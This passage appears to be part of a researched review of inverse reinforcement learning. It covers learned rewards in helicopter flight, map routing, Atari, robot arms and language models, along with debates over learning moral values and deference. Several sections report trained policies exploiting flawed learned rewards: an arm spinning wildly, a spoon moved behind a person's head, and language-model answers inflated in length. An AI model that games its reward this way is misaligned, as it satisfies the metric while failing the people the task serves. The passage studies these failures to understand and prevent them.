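Better prediction could not have shown that the reward was right, because the reasonable and reversed explanations of the commuter predict her behaviour equally well. Kim and colleagues describe the learned reward as a summary of a participant's behaviour in one environment, not as the participant's true reward. They suggest testing the inferred planning depth by changing people's foresight directly, for instance by putting them under time pressure. The same experiment could test the reward. If the method has separated what people want from how they plan, time pressure should reduce the inferred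 depth and leave the inferred reward unchanged, provided that hurrying people doesn't also change what they want.

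## Do learned rewards lead to the intended behaviour, including in new situations?

Researchers test whether a learned reward is good enough to use by training a policy on it and measuring how well that policy does the task. In simulations, they usually write the true reward themselves and hide it from the learner, so they can score the result exactly. Nobody knows the true reward of a real pilot or driver, so in those cases they have to compare the policy's behaviour with what people did.

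### Helicopters and road routes

Stanford's autonomous helicopters were an early success of learning from demonstrations, but IRL played only a limited part. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, flew a 13-pound model helicopter through flips, rolls and steep sideways circles that no autonomous helicopter had completed before. Their reward was a weighted sum of 24 features, such as squared errors in position and abrupt changes in the controls. To find the weights, they recorded a pilot's flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which tries a series of weights to match the expert. Many of those weights were unsafe to fly, so the researchers chose the final weights by hand. They followed the idea behind the algorithm, changing the weights for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot, and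 needed only a few rounds.

Four years later, the team inferred a flight path instead of a reward. For *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), an expert pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept about five good attempts. Each attempt missed the intended path in a different way, so an algorithm could estimate that path by aligning the flights in time and treating each one as a noisy copy. The researchers then chose a reward that penalised departures from the path, and found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked. The helicopters flew as well as the pilot and often better. This is good evidence that several flawed demonstrations can reveal what someone was trying to do, but it is little evidence about learned rewards, because the researchers supplied the reward themselves.

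Google Maps did use a learned reward. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) describe the 360-million-parameter model mentioned earlier. They used two weeks of trips on a network with 200 million states, and tested the model on trips from different dates than the ones it learned from. A recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. They mainly compared the model with a formula that added hand-tuned penalties, such as those for U-turns and unpaved roads, to the predicted travel time. The learned reward raised the share of exact matches from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent for car trips worldwide, and from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent for mopeds and scooters in nine test cities.

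The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in route quality is therefore a relative increase in agreement with the routes travellers took, which may not be the routes they preferred. The trips came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, so some may have been following its suggestions.

Much of the gain came from giving each stretch of road its own parameter. For car trips in the nine cities, the hand-tuned formula matched 42.7 per cent of routes, a learned weighted sum of general road features matched 45.5 per cent, and a model with a separate parameter for every stretch of road matched 49.3 per cent. Some of these parameters correct mistakes in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for driving through the gate, which improved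 the routes.

A reward value learned for one specific road doesn't apply to roads outside the training data. When Barnes and colleagues applied rewards learned in one region to another, accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, though local errors in the map could have the same effect.

The learned reward carries over to new destinations, which is one reason Barnes and colleagues chose to learn one. The reward for each road stays the same wherever the driver is going, and a standard search finds the best route. A table of copied actions would need a separate entry for every combination of location and destination. With 1,000 road segments and three possible turns from each, the table would need about 3 million entries, compared with 3,000 for the reward. A neural network could compress the larger table, but Google would have to run it at every step of every requested route.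 Barnes and colleagues didn't include a policy that copies drivers' actions among their baselines, so their results don't show how much accuracy it would have lost.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Like cloning, most IRL algorithms rarely do better than the demonstrator they learn from. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, overcame this limit by ranking the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to assign a reward to each moment of play, so that clips from better games get higher totals. It models the probability that one clip ranks above another with the same formula as RLHF. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits the data, because it would give every clip the same total.

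The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The demonstrations were 12 playthroughs by a partly trained program, ranked by true score. They hid the score display from the reward network, trained a new player on the learned reward, and measured that player's true score.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0 |
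| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, although each score is the average from the best of three training runs. The two imitation methods didn't receive the rankings, and the one that used cloning didn't receive the demonstrator's actions either. The comparison therefore shows what rankings and a learned reward can do together, but it doesn't isolate the reward's contribution.

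A high score also didn't always mean that the learned reward was right. In five games, the reward tracked the true score even for play much better than any demonstration. In Q*bert it tracked the score poorly, and the player succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the reward favoured long, close games.

Rankings based on true scores are free of error, so Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the demonstrations. The workers' majority judgements agreed with the true score on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. Trained on these judgements, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test using demonstrations by novice human players, ranked by score, it beat the best human in three of five games.

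### Changed environments

The games above stayed the same between the demonstrations and the test. Fu and colleagues tested adversarial IRL in environments that changed, and hid the true rewards from the learner. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, passing a wall on the left during the demonstrations and on the right during the test. In another, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs.

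The disabled ant scored 130.3 on average when it trained on the learned reward, compared with 315.5 when it trained on the true reward and −58.8 when it used a policy that GAIL had copied from the healthy ant. The learned reward was therefore much more useful than the copied policy, but it led to less than half the score of the true reward. The ant trained on the learned reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown.

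This worked only when the reward depended on the state alone. When the reward could also depend on the action, the point in the maze kept heading along its old path into the wall, as the theory of potential shaping suggests. But the restriction lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the state-only reward led to a score of 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted reward and 1,811 for the expert. An engineer may therefore have to accept lower performance in the original environment to get a reward that still works after the environment changes.

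The comparison also favoured the learned reward, because the policy trained on it could practise with the disabled ant, while the GAIL policy had to work without practice. Outside a simulator, a robot with two broken legs may not be able to practise safely.

Later work has mostly stayed in simulation. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused the same transfer tasks. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) considered the state-only restriction too strict. They let the reward depend on actions too, but trained it on a compressed description that carries as little information as possible about how the environment works. They tested it on four simulated robots.

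Another approach is to observe experts in several different environments, but expert time is expensive. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They prove that the rate at which the learned reward improves doesn't depend on how many environments are available, and in their experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations. However, the expert must be able to perform under the conditions the algorithm chooses.

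### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Developers often check a learned reward by testing whether it predicts people's preferences on examples that weren't used in training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward can pass this test and still produce terrible behaviour. They used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They wrote a true reward for each task and used it to label the better attempt in 52,326 pairs. They trained a network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

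| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training algorithm found behaviour that scored very well on the learned reward, so it didn't cause the failure. In the reaching task, the failing policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The failing arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, faster joint movement correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the network had learned a small bonus for speed. The bonus barely affected the scores of the attempts in the data, but it greatly raised the score of an arm that spun as fast as it could.

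The feeding task shows the problem most simply. Almost all the attempts in the data approached the person's mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind it. The true reward for position is roughly −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the network learned something closer to −d.

| Position of the spoon | −\|d\| | −d |
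|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | 20 |

The two formulas agree on every position in front of the person, so more comparisons between those positions would never tell them apart. Under the second formula, the best place for the spoon is as far behind the person's head as the arm can reach.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

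A test on unseen examples measures the average error over behaviour like that in the training data. Optimisation searches for the behaviour with the highest score, and a score can be high because the behaviour is good or because the reward overestimates it. Suppose that each behaviour's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then the expected true value of a behaviour with a given score is

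score × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

where σ_v measures the spread of true values and σ_e the spread of errors. If the two spreads are equal, half of a high score is real on average. If the errors are five times as spread out as the values, only 1/26 of it is real, or about 4 per cent.

Training data keeps a learned reward's errors small only for behaviour similar to that data. The behaviour that scores highest is therefore likely to lie outside the data, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find it. Tien and colleagues confirmed that the policies trained on their faulty rewards moved into situations the reward network hadn't seen.

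Noisy labels and missing information also caused problems. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent. In another version of the feeding task, the reward network received no information about the food. Success fell from 97 to 4 per cent because the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, even without information about the food.

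Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed helped greatly with reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which the robot needs. An extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully helped with scratching, but somebody had to know to add it. The researchers also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but this made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

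These rewards were learned from comparisons, as in RLHF, but the argument applies to any reward fitted to a limited range of behaviour. Adversarial IRL has a partial defence, because its classifier keeps training on the policy's current behaviour. If the policy starts putting the spoon behind the person's head, the classifier can learn that the expert never did this.

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee the right behaviour in new situations. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training. A policy trained on the true reward can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. When a policy fails in a new situation, an engineer therefore has to check both the reward and what the policy learned from it.

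### Language models

Language models usually learn from demonstrations by cloning, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with IRL on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. Their main method adds one term to the ordinary training loss for each token:

loss = −log π(a | s) + λ (log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′))²

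The first part is cloning, which is all that remains when λ is 0. The expression in brackets has the same form as the one Cao and colleagues derived for all the rewards that fit a given policy. The squared term favours small rewards and ties the probability of each token to the value of the text that follows.

This gave small improvements in task performance and more varied answers. It also needed little extra computation, because the model could learn from a fixed set of demonstrations without generating text during training. GAIL was much harder to use, and the researchers found it very difficult to keep training stable with Google's PaLM 2 model.

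These tasks have no known true reward, so Wulfmeier and colleagues checked whether the learned reward rose with standard measures of quality. They used a version of the method that also trained on some of the model's own answers. The learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a measure of word overlap for summaries, 0.43 with a similar measure for translations, and 0.17 with correct answers in mathematics. The first two measures compare the output with a reference text, so a high score partly reflects resemblance to the demonstrations. Correctness is a more independent test, but its correlation with the reward was weak. The researchers suggest this is because correctness depends only on the final number, while the reward covers every step. As with the robot arms, a correlation on ordinary outputs can't show what would happen if a model were trained intensively to increase the reward.

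Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, did train models on such a reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, although the title refers to humans. They were 4,000 answers to users' questions, half for adults and half for children. The paper's method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, how much of it covers each of five topics, and its length. For each audience, a simple classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the trained model's answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. As the model improves, PARED refits the classifier to the model's latest answers.

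The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model on 800 new prompts. The win rates leave out ties.

| Training | Win-rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then the two ratings as the reward | 73.8% |
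| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED without refitting | 58.1% |

PARED thus learned something from the demonstrations that fine-tuning had missed. Its lead over direct preference optimisation is less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (83.0 to 88.2 and 78.9 to 84.7). PARED also had outside help from the ratings. Without fine-tuning, training directly on the average of the two ratings gave a win-rate of 72.4 per cent, about the same as PARED.

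The result without refitting is another case of a policy exploiting a learned reward. The frozen classifier rated longer answers as more likely to be demonstrations. During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen answer from the model only 7.6 per cent of the time.

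Because the classifier is so simple, Wiliński and colleagues could trace the problem to its weights. Length and its square both had positive weights for both audiences, so the bonus kept growing as answers got longer. For adults, these two terms alone make the odds that an answer is a demonstration about ten times as high at 1,480 tokens as at 574. Refitting kept the average length near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with a win-rate of 83.7 per cent for the frozen classifier and 84.6 per cent with refitting.

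It's less clear that PARED recovered what made the demonstrations good. In the reported runs that began after fine-tuning, the model's answers moved further from the demonstrations on the eight features overall, even though the judge rated them higher. The judge may simply favour a certain style, and no person rated the answers. Refitting also leaves a reward that would be a poor guide for training another model, because by the end of training the classifier could barely tell the model's answers from the demonstrations.

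The results varied in other settings. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuning alone reached a win-rate of 50.1 per cent and adding PARED raised it to 61.8 per cent, but training directly on the two ratings reached 75.9 per cent. With Qwen, a different set of prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, fine-tuning alone reached 56.1 per cent, fine-tuning followed by PARED reached 66.6 per cent, and PARED without fine-tuning reached 71.7 per cent.

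### When a learned reward beats copying

Copying demonstrations can work as well as IRL, or better, when there are many demonstrations and the task stays the same. In the pedestrian and driving experiments described earlier, cloning predicted people's actions better than IRL did. IRL seems to have the advantage when there are fewer demonstrations. With 4,000 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone scored 79.0 per cent and PARED alone scored 72.1 per cent, but with 500, fine-tuning scored 57.9 per cent and PARED 64.6 per cent. Wulfmeier and colleagues also found larger gains from IRL with small datasets and with long answers, which give a cloned model's mistakes more time to accumulate.

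However, the designer's choices can matter more than which of the two methods is used. Without the length feature, PARED alone reached 84.6 per cent with 4,000 demonstrations, well above fine-tuning.

Training a machine on its own attempts helps most when it can recover from its mistakes. A car that drifts out of its lane can steer back, but a language model writes one token after another and can't take back a wrong one. Wulfmeier and colleagues think this explains why training a language model on its own text made its answers more varied but hardly improved its performance in mathematics.

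The case for learning a reward is strongest when something changes that the reward doesn't depend on, such as the destination of a trip or a robot's legs, though the machine must still be able to plan or practise under the new conditions. A reward also helps when the demonstrations are poor but somebody can say which are better, because a system that only imitates the demonstrations can't use that information to outperform the best of them.

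In all these cases, somebody has to monitor the policy's behaviour during training, using a measure other than the learned reward. With PARED, increasingly long answers and a classifier that ranked the model above its own teacher were clear warning signs. Tien and colleagues had no such signs before training the policy, because their reward models had excellent accuracy on unseen comparisons.

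## Does the method learn moral and social values, or only task goals?

Experiments have shown that IRL can learn how generously people behave in a simple game, but not that it can learn what people consider right. Testing this means comparing the learned reward with people's own judgement. Three experiments described as learning values or ethical constraints did not make that comparison.

### What people do, prefer and endorse

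A man might walk past a beggar every morning without giving anything. This behaviour could reflect a preference for keeping the money, avoiding an awkward conversation or giving through a charity instead. On reflection, he may also think that he ought to stop, and be a little ashamed that he doesn't.

A camera can record a person's behaviour, but to infer their preferences, an IRL algorithm needs an assumption about how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without one, any reward fits the behaviour. The algorithm also needs to observe situations where the candidate rewards predict different choices, such as a morning when a charity is collecting on the person's street. What the person endorses on reflection is harder to infer, since it may never affect what they do. A monthly donation set up in a calm moment may be evidence of it, but only if the observer already assumes that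 choices made in calm moments count for more.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferring one option to another can mean being disposed to choose it, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. An algorithm that observes choices learns about the disposition to choose, so calling the result a person's values treats that disposition as a considered judgement.

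### Generosity in a cooking game

Only one of the three experiments used real people. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether a machine could learn a community's values by watching its members, as a child does. They recruited 300 adults in the United States to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player ran one half of a kitchen for 60 seconds and earned 10 points for every onion soup. The partner in the other half, secretly a computer program, had to walk further for onions and called for help. The player could help by leaving an onion on a shared counter, but this took time away from making soup.

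In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The researchers then used a maximum entropy method with a neural network to learn a reward for each group. The data were 2,958 short recordings of a player carrying an onion, 476 of which ended with a gift. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, the learned value of the partner having one was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

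The researchers also applied these numbers to a game in which a simulated agent with a good income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. They replaced "the other player has an onion" with "the other agent has money", did the same for the player's own onions, and added a penalty for running out of money. Leaving that penalty aside, an agent with the Latino group's reward would give up one step of having money if the other agent gained about four such steps, while an agent with the White group's reward would require about 13. As expected, the agent with the Latino group's reward donated more often.

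This is a form of transfer, but the researchers connected onions to money by hand. They had also chosen the reward's 18 inputs, including whether the partner had an onion, so they had already identified what generosity would look like. No people played the money game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in it, though Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this. They also tried the rewards in six new kitchens, and in all six, sharing scored higher relative to cooking under the Latino group's reward. That measure compares the learned reward along two paths and doesn't show how often an agent would share.

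It is also doubtful that the numbers measure a lasting cultural value. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. Participants whose partner helped them in the second round shared about twice as much in the third, so a reward learned from the first round would have underestimated their later generosity. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. Men shared more than women, and this difference was twice as large as the cultural one. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group and 52 per cent of the Latino group. The cultural difference remained when the researchers controlled for gender, but the IRL algorithm learned from the uncorrected games, so its two rewards may partly reflect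 the different proportions of men and women.

The setting also affects what the method learns. Participants received the same payment however many soups they made, so they lost only points by being generous. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local gift-giving tradition. A reward learned from one version of the game would have mispredicted how the men played the other, although their values presumably hadn't changed.

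### Values that the researchers supplied

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), a simulated Pac-Man learned not to eat ghosts, although the game gives 200 points for eating one. The system had two policies, one that learned to score points by ordinary reinforcement learning and one that learned from a reward IRL had inferred from demonstrations. At each step, another algorithm chose which policy should act, to maximise a weighted average of the two rewards. An observer can therefore see which policy is in control at any moment.

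The demonstrations came from a program that lost 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and the learner's features came from that program's reward. IRL therefore recovered a rule the researchers had written themselves. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that Pac-Man presumably counts as ethical only because it doesn't eat ghosts. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Pac-Man received a more complex written rule that required "benevolence", and behaved the same way as under a plain ban on eating ghosts. A learner that saw only this behaviour could not have told which rule Pac-Man was following.

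The weighted average also allows game rewards to outweigh a prohibition. If the learned penalty for eating a ghost were 1,000, Pac-Man would still gain by eating one whenever the penalty's weight was below one sixth, because at one sixth the weighted reward (5/6 × 200) equals the weighted penalty (1/6 × 1,000).

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) took a more explicit approach in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separating what a value means in a given setting from how much weight an agent gives it. Their example is a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability, choosing between two routes.

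| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver takes the motorway, even though efficiency matters more to them and the city route is more efficient. An observer who already knows the scores learns from this choice only that the weight on efficiency is less than about 2.7 times the weight on sustainability. The weights also depend on the units of the scores, so a weight of 2 doesn't by itself mean that a driver cares twice as much about efficiency.

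Because the resulting reward has named parts, people can check which value led to a choice. But people also supply the names and much of their meaning. The method starts from a given list of values, and experts compare examples by each one, for instance judging which of two routes is more sustainable. IRL then infers the weights from the agent's choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. They acknowledge that this can fail for fairness, which may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another. Both of their tests, a firefighting scenario and a road network based on Shanghai's, were simulations. They leave to future work whether the model represents real people's decisions well enough.

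### Norms that a reward cannot express

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that IRL is inadequate for ethics even if the observed behaviour is good. One of their arguments is mathematical and uses a model with three states, which can be pictured as two hospital wards joined by a corridor. A nurse has to alternate between the wards, so the right move in the corridor depends on which ward the nurse has just left, but the state "in the corridor" doesn't include this information.

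For any reward defined on these states and actions, some optimal policy always makes the same move in the corridor, so a nurse who followed it would soon visit only one ward. A reward could make the two moves equally good, but then breaking the rule would score as well as keeping it. So no reward in this model captures the rule, however many rounds the learner observes.

Arnold and colleagues accept that adding the last ward visited to the description of the state would solve the problem, but point out that something other than IRL has to decide what the state should include. Every extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. If the state included the whole history, no state would ever occur twice, and nothing the machine learned in one would carry over to the next. An engineer who already knows the rule can easily add the right fact, but finding the right facts is much harder when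 the machine is supposed to discover people's norms, many of which depend on the past, as keeping a promise depends on having made one.

Another argument concerns accountability. When people judge an action, they ask what the agent intended, what its reasons were, which norms applied and what it would have done in other circumstances. One person may call a nurse for somebody in pain and another may hold the person's hand, both following the same norm of caring for those who suffer. Arnold and colleagues argue that a system that has only inferred preferences from behaviour has no explicit norm to cite, and that people can't easily correct it by talking to it.

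This argument is less conclusive, because a machine with a reward and a model of its environment can answer some questions about what it would have done under different conditions by planning again. If the reward has readable parts, as in the driving example, the machine can also give something like a reason. But saying that an action scored 0.27 more doesn't justify it to somebody who asks whether the machine had any right to take it.

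### Learning rules from behaviour

Two of the same researchers soon proposed a way to learn rules, rather than rewards, from behaviour. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), the learner searches for a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The nurse's rule is easy to write in this language because it says that the next ward after ward 1 is always ward 2, and the next ward after ward 2 is always ward 1.

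A trivial formula such as "something always happens" fits any behaviour, so the learner needs a stricter test than whether the behaviour satisfies a formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore look for a short formula that the demonstrator violates much less than someone acting at random would. They measure violations by the smallest discounted number of time steps one would have to delete for the rule to hold. Suppose the rule is "the door is always locked", the discount factor is 0.9, and a guard leaves the door unlocked only at steps 2 and 5. The guard's discounted total is 0.9² + 0.9⁵, or about 1.4. For someone who left the door unlocked at random half the time, the expected total would be 5. The large gap suggests that the guard is following the rule, with lapses.

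The hybrid design that Arnold and colleagues recommend puts such rules before reward. The machine first finds the actions that satisfy its norms as fully as possible, then maximises reward among them. A Pac-Man agent built this way would not eat a ghost for any number of points. People could also read, dispute and replace the rules, which partly addresses the complaint about accountability.

This shows that the mathematical objection applies to rewards on a fixed set of states, not to every method of inferring goals from behaviour. But somebody still has to supply the basic facts a rule can mention, such as whether the door is locked. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their method only in two simple domains. The method also finds regularities whether or not anybody regards them as obligations. If everyone in an office leaves by the back door because it's closer to the car park, the method could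 report a rule against using the front door.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a perfect record of people's preferences might be the wrong thing to give a machine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often in response to their situation. Somebody may prefer one film because it is funny and another because it is beautiful. A machine given only that person's ranking of films has little basis for predicting what they would think of a film that is neither.

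A reward function also has to rank any two options or treat them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a woman choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not think either option is better. If she valued them exactly equally, a small bonus such as paid moving costs would decide her choice, but it probably wouldn't. A machine that assigns one number to each option will almost always score one higher, and may steer her towards it.

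Preferences change too. People get used to what is available, even under oppression, and sometimes they try to acquire new tastes. When someone's earlier and later preferences conflict, the preferences themselves don't show which ones a machine should serve. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a language model trained on people's comparisons keeps serving the preferences those people had when developers collected the data.

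Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms suited to its role, and have the people affected negotiate them. A good assistant, for example, would leave hard personal choices to the user and might refuse to harm others. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this. Its labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which is a judgement about how an assistant should behave rather than what they want for themselves.

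A defender of preferences can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves consider a reward adequate in narrow settings where people readily trade one thing against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. In broader settings, a machine could aim at informed preferences, which are what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. It could estimate these by modeling how people reason with limited time and giving more weight to choices they made after long deliberation. Russell also uses "preferences" broadly enough to include concern for other people.

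An assistant that follows norms still has to make trade-offs. If it should be both honest and kind, it needs some way to choose when it can't be both, and a set of weights is a compact way to record how it should choose.

The defence is convincing for route planning, where people can trade minutes against fuel without much difficulty. Outside such settings, it implies that observing behaviour is not enough. Informed preferences concern the choices people would make after reflection they haven't done, and negotiated norms concern what people would accept from one another. Behaviour provides some evidence about both, but a machine would usually learn more by asking people.

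### Bad examples

A learner that copies a community's standards will copy its faults too. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shopper who wants a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to him, so buying it leaves him 30 dollars better off. If he steals it, he gains 60 but risks a penalty of 100, so stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the probability that the shop catches him. He therefore steals whenever p is below 30 per cent, and a machine that learns from him will learn to steal.

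The machine can also infer the wrong values from good behaviour. If the shop installs cameras that raise p to 50 per cent, the shopper pays, just like someone who thinks stealing is wrong. Using data from that shop alone, the machine can't distinguish an objection to theft from a fear of getting caught. The difference would matter when the machine acted somewhere without cameras.

Oliveira and colleagues warn that a machine that learns from a community could pick up its stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination. They suggest filtering the behaviour the machine learns from and monitoring what it does. But a filter needs a standard for what to exclude, and that standard has to come from outside the observed behaviour, for example from the law.

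### When demonstrators disagree

Combining demonstrations from people who disagree can produce a reward that describes none of them. Suppose that residents of a care home sometimes have minor falls and ask the nurses not to tell their families. Sixty per cent of the nurses think the family should know, and tell them nine times out of ten. The other 40 per cent put the resident's privacy first, and tell the family one time in ten. If all the nurses handle the same number of falls, families hear about 58 per cent of them, which is not the rate for either group.

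An algorithm that assumes a single Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 will infer that telling the family is better by ln(58/42), or about 0.32. That value describes a nurse with almost no preference, although each group has a clear preference of about 2.2 one way or the other. A machine that maximises the learned reward will tell the family every time, so the minority's view will have no effect on its actions. A machine that copies the overall frequencies will choose at random in each case, with a 58% chance of telling the family.

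Fitting one reward to everyone's behaviour is also different from averaging their rewards. Suppose the second group favours privacy so strongly that its nurses tell the family about only one fall in a thousand. Nurses overall still report about 54 per cent of falls to the family, so the single fitted reward still favours telling. But the second group's reward now favours privacy by about 6.9, so the average of the nurses' rewards favours privacy by about 1.4. The average also assumes that β is the same for every nurse, which we can't confirm from choices alone.

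RLHF has a similar problem when developers combine comparisons from many labellers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 result that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule based on how each person ranks the options. They warn that if most labellers fail to notice a form of discrimination, the trained system is likely to cause harm. The remedies they discuss include choosing labellers from among the people most affected and, when disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

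Learning a separate reward for each group, as Oliveira and colleagues did, shows how the groups differ, but people within a group also differ. If sharing in the cooking game had followed a bell curve within each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant in only about 61 per cent of pairs. A machine that used a person's ethnicity to choose its reward would often be wrong about that person.

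Separate rewards also don't show what to do when one decision affects members of both groups. In a summary of a paper by its researcher Iason Gabriel, DeepMind (2020) says technical work alone cannot settle which values to choose. It calls for principles that treat people fairly and win broad support despite their disagreements. In the care home, both groups of nurses might accept a rule that staff ask each resident on arrival what to tell the family. IRL would not infer that rule from the recordings, because no nurse has ever followed it.

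## Does uncertainty about what people want make a machine defer to them?

Uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a reason to let them overrule it, but only while it has more confidence in their judgement than in its own, and only if it is uncertain about the right things. This argument comes from a version of IRL in which the person and the machine work together.

### Teaching and asking

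In ordinary IRL, the machine watches someone who acts as if it were not there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is an inefficient way to learn. A robot learns very little by watching someone quickly make a cup of coffee. It would learn more if the person tried to teach it, for example by also showing it where the spare coffee is, and if it could ask what a button does.

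In what researchers now usually call an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both do better if the robot learns θ, so both have a reason to communicate.

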